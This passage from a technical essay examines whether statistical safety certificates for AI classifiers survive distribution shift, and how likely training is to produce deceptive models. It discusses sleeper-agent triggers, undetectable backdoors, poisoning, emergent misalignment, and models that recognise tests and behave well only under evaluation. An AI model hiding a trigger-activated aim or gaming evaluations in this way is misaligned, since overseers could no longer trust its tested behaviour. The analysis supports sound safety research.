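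Existing detectors don't clearly meet the first condition. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues, 2024) fitted linear classifiers to the internal activations of models with installed triggers. These probes predicted when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one.) But the bad cases were prompts that contained the trigger. On other prompts, a probe that works correctly gives a low score to both h and h′, because both are about to behave well. The average probe score on the training distribution would therefore be low for both.

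Such a probe could still be useful as an alarm in deployment, since it might stop the model when the trigger appears. Relying on it would require evidence that it works on triggers the researchers did not install, which a certificate from the training distribution doesn't provide.

Some aims leave traces in ordinary behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score chatbot replies during training. They then asked four teams, who didn't know this, to investigate the model. Three teams found the hidden objective, using methods that included examining the model's internal features and searching its training data. The fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, did not find it. However, this objective affected replies to everyday requests, which gave the teams evidence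 they would not get from a model that acts on its objective only after a rare trigger.

There is also a theoretical limit on what testing alone can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can give it a hidden trigger that no efficient procedure can detect by querying it. Access to the weights may help, but even then the computation that checks for the trigger could be too obscure for anyone to recognise in practice. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such triggers.

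*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests scoring what a model would do in situations that testers can describe but not create. An adversary proposes a description, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", without having to find the factors. An overseer estimates how likely that situation is in deployment and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it occurs. Developers can multiply the two probabilities and use the result as a penalty in training.

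This score concerns the relevant behaviour, but its accuracy depends on the overseer. The overseer has to predict what the model would do on inputs nobody can sample, which probably requires understanding how the model works internally. In the post's proposal, the overseer is a more capable system built from the model, so the overseer also has to be trustworthy. A statistical bound could limit how much the overseer's average estimate would change on new examples, but it couldn't show that the estimates were right.

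## Extending a bound to new conditions

A certificate computed on one distribution can still provide information about another if the company can put an upper limit on how much the two differ. The methods for doing this vary in what the company must know about deployment, and some of this can be learned only from labeled deployment data.

### When inputs become more common

Write S for the training distribution and T for the deployment distribution. Suppose that no labelled pair is more than C times as likely under T as under S. Each pair then contributes at most C times as much to the risk as it did before, so

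R_T(h) ≤ C · R_S(h)

A certified risk of 0.1% becomes 5% at C = 50. The lowest certificate on BeaverTails, 16.9%, exceeds 100% at C = 6 and is therefore vacuous. If a pair has positive probability under T but zero under S, C is infinite and the inequality doesn't limit the risk under T.

*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) adds such pairs' share of deployment, η, to the limit, because the model could get all of them wrong. If 2% of deployment pairs are of this kind and C = 50 for the rest, a certified limit of 0.1% becomes 50 × 0.1% + 2% = 7%.

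The C-fold limit is loose when only a few inputs become much more common. Suppose one topic grows from 0.02% of all pairs to 1%, and the other pairs keep their relative frequencies. C is again 50, so the limit is 5%. But even a classifier that gets every pair on that topic wrong would have a risk of only about 1.1%. In one form of their bound, Germain and colleagues average the squared ratio over S instead of taking its maximum, which lowers the limit here to 3.8%.

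A company that knows the ratio for every labelled example can also multiply each example's loss by that ratio. The average of these weighted losses estimates the deployment risk directly. However, a weighted loss can be as large as C, so the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is C times as wide. With 100,000 held-out examples and C = 50, the margin grows from 0.39 to about 19 percentage points.

*A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) points out that unlabelled inputs may be enough to estimate both the ratio and η under covariate shift, where the frequencies of inputs change but their correct labels don't. This is difficult for text, because almost every conversation is new and the estimate depends on which conversations the analyst treats as similar. A sample also can't establish that C is small. If a kind of input has probability 10⁻⁹ in training and 5% in deployment,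 C is 50 million, and no realistic training sample would distinguish it from one with probability zero.

### Bounds that compare two distributions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, avoid the ratio by considering only differences that matter to a given set of classifiers. For every classifier h in the set,

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + D + λ

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the set, between how often the two disagree on S and how often they disagree on T. λ is the smallest sum of risk on S and risk on T that any single classifier in the set achieves.

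The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves this smallest total. On T, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most D higher on T than on S, and on S they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error rate of h on T is therefore at most the error rate of h* on T, plus D, plus the error rates of h and h* on S, which is the bound.

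D doesn't depend on labels. Adaptations with an 80-bit description give at most 2⁸⁰ classifiers and fewer than 2¹⁶⁰ pairs. With 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, a union bound shows with 95% confidence that the estimated change in disagreement is within 3.4 percentage points of the true change for all pairs at once. Nobody can check that many pairs, so Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. An accuracy of 60% on equal numbers of each would give an estimate of D = 0.2. If another classifier of the relevant kind could do better, that estimate is too low and the resulting limit may be invalid.

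λ is the term that nobody can estimate without labels from deployment. Suppose the company changes its policy on medical advice, which reverses the correct label for 8% of pairs. The inputs are the same as before, so D is zero. But any classifier must be wrong about those pairs under one of the two policies, so λ is at least 8%.

A small λ isn't enough to make the bound tight either. In the two-model argument, h could be right everywhere, which would make λ zero. If the trigger appears in 30% of deployment inputs and all of these should be labeled unsafe, h and h′ never disagree in training but disagree on 30% of deployment inputs. D is then at least 0.3, which loosens the bound for h as much as for h′.

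*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a later bound by Mansour and colleagues that also covers other losses. This bound replaces λ with a term based on the best classifier for each distribution. It can be tighter, but finding the best classifier for T still requires labels from T.

Germain and colleagues give a PAC-Bayes version, which uses an average over the posterior Q instead of the worst pair. Draw two classifiers independently from Q. Let d(Q) be the probability that they disagree and e(Q) the probability that both are wrong. When there are only two labels, they disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong, so R(Q) = ½d(Q) + e(Q). Applying this to both distributions gives

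R_T(Q) ≤ R_S(Q) + ½|d_T(Q) − d_S(Q)| + |e_T(Q) − e_S(Q)|

Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the disagreements. Estimating the last term again requires labels from deployment, and Germain and colleagues write that in practice they assume this term is low and neglect it. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Ma and Michailidis, 2026) extends the bound to data that depend on the past, and the same term remains.

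Neglecting this term is hard to justify for a safety certificate. Lamb and colleagues certify single classifiers. If Q puts all its weight on one classifier, two classifiers drawn from it never disagree, and the bound becomes R_T ≤ R_S + |R_T − R_S|, which is true of any two numbers. A broader Q doesn't help if all its classifiers inherit the same trigger from a pretrained model, because they would fail together and their disagreements would look normal.

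A second bound by Germain and colleagues has no such term. In its simplest form it is

R_T(Q) ≤ ½d_T(Q) + C · e_S(Q) + η

For example, if two draws disagree on 1% of deployment inputs and are both wrong on 0.05% of training inputs, then with C = 50 the limit is 3% plus η. All the labels come from S, but the company again has to know C and η.

### Sampling environments

Suppose the company sells its chatbot to many businesses, each with its own distribution of conversations. If the company samples businesses at random and measures the classifier's error at each one, it can bound the expected error at a new business from the same population. The bound limits only the average, so the error may still vary widely between businesses.

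*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) extends a PAC-Bayes bound to robots in new environments. Each training example is a whole environment, such as a field of obstacles or an object to grasp. A control policy, which turns sensor readings into actions, runs in each environment and receives a loss between 0 and 1. The prior is a distribution over policies, fixed before anyone sees the environments. McAllester's bound then applies unchanged, with n as the number of environments, even if the moments within a run depend strongly on each other.

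With 1,000 simulated environments, the researchers guaranteed that a ground robot would cross at least 87.9% of new ones without a collision. With 2,000 objects, they guaranteed a success rate of at least 70.6% for grasping. For a small drone, the guaranteed success rate was 88.6%, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. At 95% confidence, those flights alone rule out only success rates below about 72%. They also took place in a real netted area, whereas the guarantee covers new environments from the simulated distribution.

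The drawback of this approach is a much smaller n. If the company has 100,000 labelled pairs from 50 businesses, n is 50. For an 80-bit adaptation, the Occam margin is about 81 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for 100,000 independent pairs.

Majumdar and colleagues also allow the new environments to come from a different distribution, if its KL divergence from the old one is at most a known number B, which, like C, someone has to supply. The simplest version of their bound adds B to the average of exp(cost − 1). That average is about 0.37 even for a policy that never fails, so the bound is very loose for good policies.

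In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026) bound a policy's expected reward in one environment, using recorded runs in which each step depends on the last. The bound doesn't cover new environments, and it requires a finite mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps after which the state no longer depends on where the process started.

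The method can use runs recorded under another policy, weighting each run by how much more likely it is under the new policy. It caps very large weights. Because the rewards are never negative, the cap can only lower the estimated reward, so the certificate stays valid but becomes more conservative. A company estimating harm couldn't safely use the same cap, because it would lower the estimated harm and could hide the rare runs that matter most.

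### Sampling requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua sample requirements, as in the test described earlier. In their framework, Aligned-PAC, they call each requirement, with its loss, distribution and threshold, a "proxy". They aim for a model that meets as many as possible of a population of requirements, including ones that its developers never used in training.

The main example is a self-driving car. Developers want it to drive safely and comfortably, but they can't write that down as one loss, so they may train it to imitate people. However, people often roll through stop signs, and, as described earlier, rare hazards barely affect the average imitation score. Developers can use separate proxies to measure imitation on ordinary roads, full stops at stop signs and collisions in hazardous situations. They can give the hazard proxy a large weight even if hazards are rare on real roads.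 Once the model imitates well enough, better imitation can't compensate for collisions.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's first theorem concerns a finished model. If its expected loss on a proxy is r and the threshold is τ, its score is (r − τ)² when r exceeds τ and zero otherwise. The "mis-alignment gap" is the average score over the whole population of proxies minus the average over the training proxies. To estimate this gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, an evaluator needs

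N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² fresh proxies and k = 1/ε examples from each

with both numbers rounded up. The evaluator also makes N random draws from the training proxies and takes k new examples for each draw, so the total is 2Nk examples. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that means 3,506 fresh proxies and 70,120 examples.

By Hoeffding's inequality, each of the two averages of N scores is unlikely to differ from its expected value by more than ε/4. Estimating each loss from only k examples raises that expected value by at most 1/(4k), which is no more than ε/4. So each average is likely to be within ε/2 of its true value, and the difference between them is likely to be within ε of the true difference.

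An ε of 0.1 is coarse because the scores are squares. A model whose loss exceeded the threshold by 30 percentage points on every proxy in the population would have an average score of 0.09. If it met all its training requirements, the gap would also be 0.09, which the evaluator couldn't reliably distinguish from zero. With ε = 0.01, the formula requires about 350,000 fresh proxies and 70 million examples. A more elaborate estimator in the same paper needs fewer examples, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, in general, the number of proxies must grow as 1/ε² whatever the method.

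The theorem describes a held-out test in which the held-out items are requirements. It doesn't use a prior over models, because the model is fixed before the evaluation. A prior could help determine how many training proxies a learner needs before success on them implies success on new ones, which the paper leaves open. For a finite list of models whose exact losses are known, a union bound answers this question, but the paper has no useful bound for large neural networks trained in the usual way.

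Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that their framework doesn't fully solve alignment. Its guarantees are all relative to the chosen population of proxies. Many near-duplicate proxies may leave important parts of the task unspecified, and an AI system that generates requirements may share blind spots with the model it tests. If the generator adapts to the model's behaviour, the sampling assumption no longer holds as stated. Developers who use the results to change or select the model need a new evaluation or a correction for that selection.

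### Sampling the new cases

The company can label a sample of the deployment data instead of predicting how deployment will differ. Suppose that each week it chooses 300 pairs at random from everything the classifier judged, and annotators find no errors. It can then be 95% confident that the classifier got at most 1% of that week's pairs wrong. This holds whatever produced the conversations, because choosing the pairs at random makes the samples independent. To be 95% confident that all 52 weekly limits hold, the company would need to label about 700 pairs a week and find no errors.

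But the certificate covers a week that is already over. Huang and colleagues describe the same problem in forecasting, where true outcomes arrive late and may reflect conditions that have since passed. Their method keeps the original forecasting model fixed and trains a small correction as outcomes arrive, with a gate that lets it fall back on the original forecast.

The company could also hold answers back until someone has checked a sample. If it checks 300 of 10,000 answers, though, a single harmful answer has only a 3% chance of being in the sample.

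Paul Christiano's *Learning the Prior* (2020) suggests a way to get labels for new questions before their outcomes are known. Suppose developers have answered questions from past years and want answers to questions about the future. Ordinarily, they would train a network on the old questions and rely on its inductive biases for the new ones. Christiano proposes that they first search for a text z, containing background assumptions and explanations, that maximises

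log Prior(z) + Σ log Pr(y | x, z)

where x is an old question and y its answer. People judge how plausible z is and how strongly it supports each answer. They then use z to answer some of the new questions, and a network learns to imitate them. A useful z might be far too long for anyone to read, so people would need help from other AI systems to make these judgements.

In a response the same year, Evan Hubinger emphasised that this lets developers check the network's answers. People with z can answer any new question, so developers can compare the network's answers with people's on a random sample of the questions they care about. An ordinary generalization bound then applies to the rest of those questions.

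That bound limits how often the network differs from people who use z, which isn't the same as how often it is wrong. If z explains the past well but is mistaken about the future, the network can reproduce its mistakes with a certified error near zero. Unlike a PAC-Bayes prior, then, the human prior has to be right, in the sense that it favours explanations that remain true in new conditions. (Some Bayesian guarantees dispense with independent sampling altogether, but they assume that the truth has positive prior weight.)

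### A model that recognises the test

These methods still assume representative sampling, but of businesses, requirements or weeks rather than individual pairs. A model that can tell evaluation from deployment can break this assumption too. If every test runs in a simulator with recognisable accounts and file names, every test input contains a cue that deployment inputs lack. Deployment inputs then have zero probability under the test distribution, and C is infinite even if people can't see the difference. A deceptive model could meet all 3,506 requirements because it detected that each was a test.

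Random checks after deployment are harder to defeat. If the company draws its sample after the classifier has labelled the week's pairs, the labels can't depend on which ones annotators will see. The classifier can still behave well this week and badly in a later one, when the conditions that trigger bad behavior occur. Similarly, the network in Christiano's scheme can't distinguish the checked questions from the others if they all arrive in the same form, but it could if the checks ran on a separate system.

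The table lists what a user of each method has to assume and how a failure might become visible.

| Method | Assumption | Sign of failure | Silent when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | No input becomes more than C times as likely | Inputs unlike any in the old sample | The new inputs are too rare to appear in a sample |
| Domain-adaptation bound | λ is small | Errors on newly labelled deployment pairs | Nobody labels deployment data |
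| Sampled environments | The new environment comes from the same population | Costs in the new environment exceed those in the sample | The difference affects only rare, severe events |
| Aligned-PAC | The proxies represent what developers want | A harmful reply that violates no proxy | The proxy writers share the model's blind spot |
| Weekly relabelling | Next week resembles this week | A rise in the sampled error rate | The first failure is irreversible |
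| Learning the prior | z holds for the new questions | Outcomes contradict the answers | Outcomes arrive too late or nobody can observe them |

The separating classifier that Ben-David and colleagues use to estimate D can also detect differences between evaluation and deployment inputs. The company trains it on some inputs from each source and tests it on others. If it correctly labels 52% of 10,000 test inputs, half from each source, its accuracy is four standard errors above chance, so the two sources very probably differ. The same test can reveal whether an evaluation looks artificial, since the model may also be able to use a difference that a simple classifier finds.

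A result at chance is weaker evidence, because a more capable model may detect a cue that the separating classifier missed. The alarm also can't detect a change in the correct labels alone, such as the one caused by the new policy on medical advice. And a dangerous kind of input may be so rare that the alarm's sample contains no examples of it.

An alarm can't respond to conditions that haven't arrived yet. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) models a world that switches between calm periods and crises. The change in a model's risk equals the change in the share of data that comes from crises, multiplied by how much higher the risk is in a crisis than in a calm period. For example, if crises grow from 2% to 20% of the data and the error rate is 30 percentage points higher in them, the risk rises by 5.4 percentage points.

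On 25 years of stock-index data, a penalty computed afterwards from the crises that occurred had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the gap between training and deployment error. Estimates made from the training data alone showed no significant correlation. These results come from a preprint about financial markets, so they are only modest evidence about other settings. But Poudel's theoretical argument doesn't depend on the market data. Two worlds can produce identical data in calm periods and require different predictions in a crisis, so a learner trained only on calm data can't distinguish them.

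## Estimating how much prior weight deceptive models have

When no available sample contains the trigger, a company might still argue that training is unlikely to produce a deceptive model. That argument also uses a prior, but unlike a PAC-Bayes bound, it requires the prior to match how likely training actually is to produce each model.

Suppose for now that training selects models as Bayes' rule would. Let D be a deceptive model, and let H be an honest one, which behaves well in training and has no hidden aim. Then

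P(D | data) / P(H | data) = [P(D) / P(H)] × [P(data | D) / P(data | H)]

If a deceptive model and an honest model fit the training data equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds after training are the same as the prior odds. More data of the same kind won't change them. If the deceptive model's description is 10 bits shorter, a code-length prior gives it odds of 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, over the honest model.

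Those 10 bits would barely change a certificate, because the Occam margin depends on the square root of the logarithm of the prior weight. The odds depend on the weight itself, so a prior that is accurate enough for a useful bound can be far too inaccurate to estimate them.

The odds also depend on how many models of each kind there are. Suppose one honest model has a 1,000-bit description and about a million (2²⁰) deceptive models have 1,010-bit descriptions. Each deceptive model has 1/1,024 of the honest model's prior weight, but together they have 1,024 times its weight.

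### Why simplicity might favour deception

Evan Hubinger argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that the odds probably favour deception. He considers training so thorough that every surviving model understands exactly what its developers want. He treats each model as a combination of a world model, a planning procedure and a goal. All the models need roughly the same world model and planning procedure to do well, so their description lengths differ mainly because of their goals.

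An honest model could encode the developers' goal in full, which takes many bits if the goal is complicated. It could instead encode a pointer to that goal, such as an instruction to do what certain people want, but the pointer has to pick out the right thing in every training situation, which also takes bits. A deceptive model needs only some goal that extends beyond training, such as collecting gold coins. It can work out from its world model that behaving well now will let it collect more coins later. Making the developers' goal more complicated therefore lengthens the honest models but not the deceptive one. Also, far more goals could motivate deception than match what the developers want.

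Hubinger thinks that a preference for fast models would favour honest models over deceptive ones, because a deceptive model has to do extra reasoning to get from its own goal to good behaviour. But he expects developers to avoid such a preference because it makes models generalize badly. He cites an experiment with translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest models that fitted the training data perfectly had the worst test performance.

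This analysis assumes that similar training runs produce similar models, whatever path each run takes. The evidence is mixed. Some networks trained on arithmetic fail to generalize for a long time and then learn the exact algorithm, which suggests that the path doesn't matter much. But copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalized very differently. Hubinger leans slightly towards thinking the path doesn't matter.

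If it does matter, he has a separate argument. Early in training, a model picks up rough goals that only partly match what the developers want. Correcting these goals could take many small steps, while extending them into the long term might take only one, and the model would then have a reason to behave well in training. This argument depends on which changes gradient descent makes first, so comparing the lengths of finished models can't settle it.

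Hubinger doesn't claim to know how large deceptive models' advantage is. He suggests that a modest change to training might overcome an advantage of 10 bits. For example, developers with a reliable test for honesty could train about 1,000 models independently and expect to find roughly one honest model. If the advantage is 10,000 bits, the odds against any given model being honest are about 10³⁰¹⁰ to 1, and no feasible amount of retraining would help.

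### How many bits a goal costs

*Scheming AIs* distinguishes several senses of "simplicity" that people use in this argument. Hubinger means the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in an ordinary programming language. Carlsmith prefers to measure how many of the network's parameters the algorithm uses, because gradient descent has a limited number of them. People also sometimes call a hypothesis simple just because it has a high prior probability. In that sense, simpler models are more likely by definition, so we learn nothing about deception.

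Program length also depends on the programming language, and Carlsmith says it isn't clear when the constant added by switching languages matters. It matters a great deal here. If translating between two languages takes a one-kilobyte compiler in each direction, switching can change the difference in length between two models by up to 16,000 bits, so a 10-bit advantage for deception in one language could be a large disadvantage in the other.

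Carlsmith avoids this problem by counting parameters when he estimates how many a simpler goal could save. He assumes that a model with a trillion parameters represents at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty and uses at most 1% of its parameters to do so. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model.

But a deceptive model can't leave out the concept of honesty, because it needs to understand what its developers want in order to behave accordingly. The comparison should therefore count only the bits needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits can specify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a deceptive model would save at most about 50 parameters, or one in 20 billion of the model's parameters. Carlsmith concludes that the difference in simplicity may be very small.

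However, whether 50 bits is small depends on how strongly training penalizes length. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, a 50-bit advantage favors the simpler model by about 10¹⁵ to 1. If simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other uses, as in the explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing, freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion would make almost no difference. Hubinger and Carlsmith could therefore agree on the number of bits and still disagree greatly about the odds. Carlsmith explicitly declines to assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity.

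The saving could also be negative, because a deceptive model might need extra parameters to decide when to behave well and when to stop, and 50 parameters wouldn't be enough to implement much. The developers' goal might be simple too. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger and others consider "minimise next-token prediction error" about as simple as the simplest long-term goals.

If training strongly favoured simple goals, and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, then training a model on a game about gold coins should give it the goal of maximising hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts that this would happen. Training might turn a concept into a goal more easily if the concept was important in training, but that would help honest models too, since what the developers want is important throughout training.

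The argument for deception still applies if every concept has a pointer of the same length. No individual goal is then simpler than another, but more goals may motivate deception than match what the developers want. If a billion of the 2⁵⁰ concepts would motivate deception and only one matches, equal weights give odds of a billion to one in favor of deception. A comment on Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) similarly argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same prior. A specification that leaves the goal open is short, and many models satisfy it.

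### What a count of models can support

Belrose and Pope object that the same kind of counting would predict that neural networks can't generalize at all. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and an enormous number of functions give the right answers to those 992. Nearly all of these functions get nearly all the other problems wrong. If training had picked among them with equal probability, the network would have gotten about one new problem in 20,000 right.

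Networks can represent the bad functions, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain this. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fit the training set and fail on other examples. These networks had nearly perfect training accuracy, but their test accuracy was below 53% on a task where guessing gets 50%. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5% test accuracy, even though many of the bad networks were nearby in parameter space.

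These results rule out equal weights over functions, but not weights based on description length. Storing 992 separate answers, each with 19,999 possibilities, takes about 14,000 bits, while a program for addition could take a few hundred. A code-length prior therefore strongly favours the function that generalizes, so a supporter of Hubinger's argument can accept these results.

Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. They argue that simplicity should favour overfitting, because an overfitted network could do something very simple on new inputs, such as always giving the same answer. This leaves out the 14,000 bits needed to memorise the training answers. Hubinger's comparison doesn't leave out anything that large, provided that every capable model needs the same world model and planning procedure.

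Belrose and Pope's objection to counting goals is harder to answer. Counting goals assumes that a network's goal is a separate part, which training could replace without changing the rest. They argue that networks are more likely to learn many habits that apply in different situations, and that "goal" is just our description of the resulting behaviour. If so, there would be no well-defined list of goals to count, and no pointer whose length we could measure. Hubinger himself doesn't necessarily expect models to have his three parts. A model made of habits could still behave differently when it detects deployment, but his estimate of description length wouldn't apply to it.

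The 2026 post *counting arguments in ai safety* makes a more general objection to equal weights, using a well-known puzzle about drawing a random chord across a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inside the circle is 1/3 if we choose two random endpoints, but 1/2 if we choose a random distance from the centre along a random radius. "Random" therefore has no single meaning until we specify how the chord is drawn. The post accepts that our ignorance should make us uncertain about what goals AI systems will have, but does not accept that this makes catastrophe probable.

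Belrose and Pope go further and estimate a chance of perhaps 0.1% or less that future systems will scheme without being designed to. The failure of the counting argument isn't enough to justify an estimate this low, since a bad argument for deception isn't evidence against it. They also point to two biases in networks. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which might be poor at the chains of reasoning involved in scheming. Networks are also biased toward functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a trigger causes a sudden change in output.

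Neither point seems strong enough to support such a small number. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can take many more steps than one pass through the network allows. Language models also have to react sharply to small changes in ordinary text, since the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request. The date-triggered models in *Sleeper Agents* show that networks can learn an abrupt trigger, but researchers deliberately trained them to have it, so the experiment doesn't measure how often one would arise by itself.

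Another problem is that gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network of fixed size, rather than searching over programs of different lengths. An honest version and a deceptive version of the network therefore have the same number of parameters and run for about the same time per token. We can't learn anything about such a network by counting programs unless program length is related to something that differs between parameter settings.

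Developers draw a network's starting parameters from an initialization distribution, and a behaviour's volume is the share of that distribution that produces it. Suppose a behaviour requires k independent parameters to be positive, and each is positive half the time. Its volume is 2⁻ᵏ, and a behaviour that requires 10 fewer positive parameters has 1,024 times the volume. The number of bits in a description corresponds to −log₂ of the volume, and researchers can try to estimate the volume without writing any program.

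### Measuring volume in real networks

Under the Levin bound, as Carlsmith summarises it, the probability that random parameters implement a function f is at most 2^(−K(f) + c), where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f and c is a constant that doesn't depend on f. Carlsmith suspects that the bound tells us very little. Any distribution over parameters provides a way to encode functions in which the more probable ones automatically have shorter descriptions. The constant c is also unknown and could easily be larger than the 10 or 50 bits at issue. And since the bound is only an upper limit, it doesn't show that simple functions are probable.

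Carlsmith finds the experiments more informative. In small networks with binary inputs, random parameters produced a function more often if it had a short description under a standard compression method.

Mingard and colleagues (2021) tested whether training follows the same probabilities. They compared how often gradient descent produced a particular function with how often random sampling from the initialization distribution would, counting only samples that performed well. According to *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the two were fairly similar. This supports the idea that training approximates Bayesian inference with the initialization distribution as its prior. But an approximate match isn't enough here, because if gradient descent produced one function 1,000 times as often as random sampling did, the difference would cancel an advantage of about 10 bits.

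Random sampling is also impossible for networks of a useful size. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume around a network that training has already found. They start at its parameters and move away in a random direction until the network's output probabilities differ too much from the original ones, usually by an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats. They record the distance r and repeat this for many directions. With uniform weights over parameter space, the estimated volume is

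V ≈ Bₙ × average of rⁿ

where n is the number of parameters and Bₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. In practice, they mostly weight the region by the initialization distribution instead, because some directions never change the output and would make the ordinary volume infinite.

The power n makes the estimate very difficult. In a network with 3.4 million parameters, a direction that extends 1% further contributes about 10¹⁴⁷⁰⁰ times as much to the average. Nearly all the volume lies in a few long directions that random sampling almost never finds, so the basic estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by sampling more often from directions that are likely to be long, then reweighting the samples to correct for this. They find these directions using gradient information that Adam, a common training algorithm, already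 stores.

The estimate is unlikely to be much too high. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by 100 orders of magnitude or more is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. So when two methods give different values for the same network, the larger value is almost certainly closer to the truth, but nobody knows how far below the true volume the larger value is.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated volume is 1 in 10^(3.6×10⁸), which corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits. Detecting a 10-bit difference between two such models would require estimates accurate to about one part in 120 million.

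Scherlis and Belrose also tested whether the method can detect a hidden fault. They trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one normally and one "poisoned" with an extra loss term that rewarded it for failing on a separate set of images. Both did well on the ordinary training images, where their behaviour was indistinguishable. At the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller volume than the normal one, even when the researchers measured volume using only the ordinary training images. Earlier in training, its volume had been larger.

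This is encouraging, because it suggests that behaviour on images the researchers didn't use in the measurement can affect the volume. Scherlis and Belrose hope such estimates might eventually help detect backdoors or scheming. But poisoning made the classifier fail on a broad set of images, which is unlike pursuing a coherent aim only when one rare trigger appears. The result also compares two underestimates, so it could be misleading if the method missed more of the volume around the poisoned network.

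A trigger might not affect this measurement at all. Suppose some of a network's parameters only check for the trigger and switch the behaviour. Changing them has no effect on ordinary inputs, so a measurement on those inputs treats them as free to vary. The region around the deceptive network then includes many networks with a broken trigger, and its volume can be as large as that of the region around an honest network. Measuring on inputs that contain the trigger would avoid this, but the company would have to know what the trigger is.

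Even exact volumes wouldn't give the odds by themselves. For two groups of networks A and B that both fit the training data, Scherlis and Belrose write

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [density of A / density of B]

The density of a group of networks is how many times more often training ends in that group than random initialization lands there. If deceptive networks have 1,024 times the volume of honest ones but 1/1,024 of the density, training is equally likely to produce either. In Hubinger's terms, any effect of the path training takes appears in the density. Scherlis and Belrose think density is unlikely to be exactly equal across networks with the same loss, and find it more plausible that the volume term is larger than the density term. Their experiments are consistent with this but don't measure the density term.

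The formula also uses the total volume of each group of networks, while a measurement around one trained network covers only one region. Deceptive networks might occupy many small regions, each around a different goal, so a smaller volume around one deceptive network doesn't show that deceptive networks are rarer in total.

### How cheap is broad misbehaviour?

Fine-tuning experiments can also show which behaviour training tends to produce when several fit the data. The most relevant ones concern emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow kind of bad output begins to misbehave on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Some of the models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. Turner and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical advice,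 risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

A model trained on insecure code could fit the data either by learning only to write insecure code or by becoming generally harmful. If both fit equally well, the training data can't explain which one a developer gets, just as they can't explain whether a developer gets an honest or a deceptive model.

In these experiments, small changes to a pretrained model were enough to cause broad misbehaviour. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code using LoRA. At low ranks, 3.4% of the model's answers to eight unrelated questions were misaligned. Rank 1 replaces the 25 million entries of a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix with 10,000 adjustable numbers. Even at that rank, the model's activations had already moved in a direction associated with misaligned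 answers.

Drake and Eberstadt also took such a direction from one model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. A direction is a list of a few thousand numbers, and the pretrained model already contains whatever these answers require, so the extra description needed to produce them can be short.

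Good behaviour can take just as few parameters to add. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that a rank-1 change was also enough for effective safety training in a 14-billion-parameter model. This fits Carlsmith's point that a model that already has the relevant concepts needs few extra parameters to act on any of them. Neither result shows which change is shorter, and the prior odds depend on the difference in length.

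*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues directly compared broad and narrow misbehaviour and found that models reach the broad solution much more easily, judging by its efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues looked for an exception by training a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They found no run that was substantially less misaligned while fitting the training data as well or better. However, they tested only one model and one dataset, and the schedules may all have led to the same solution.

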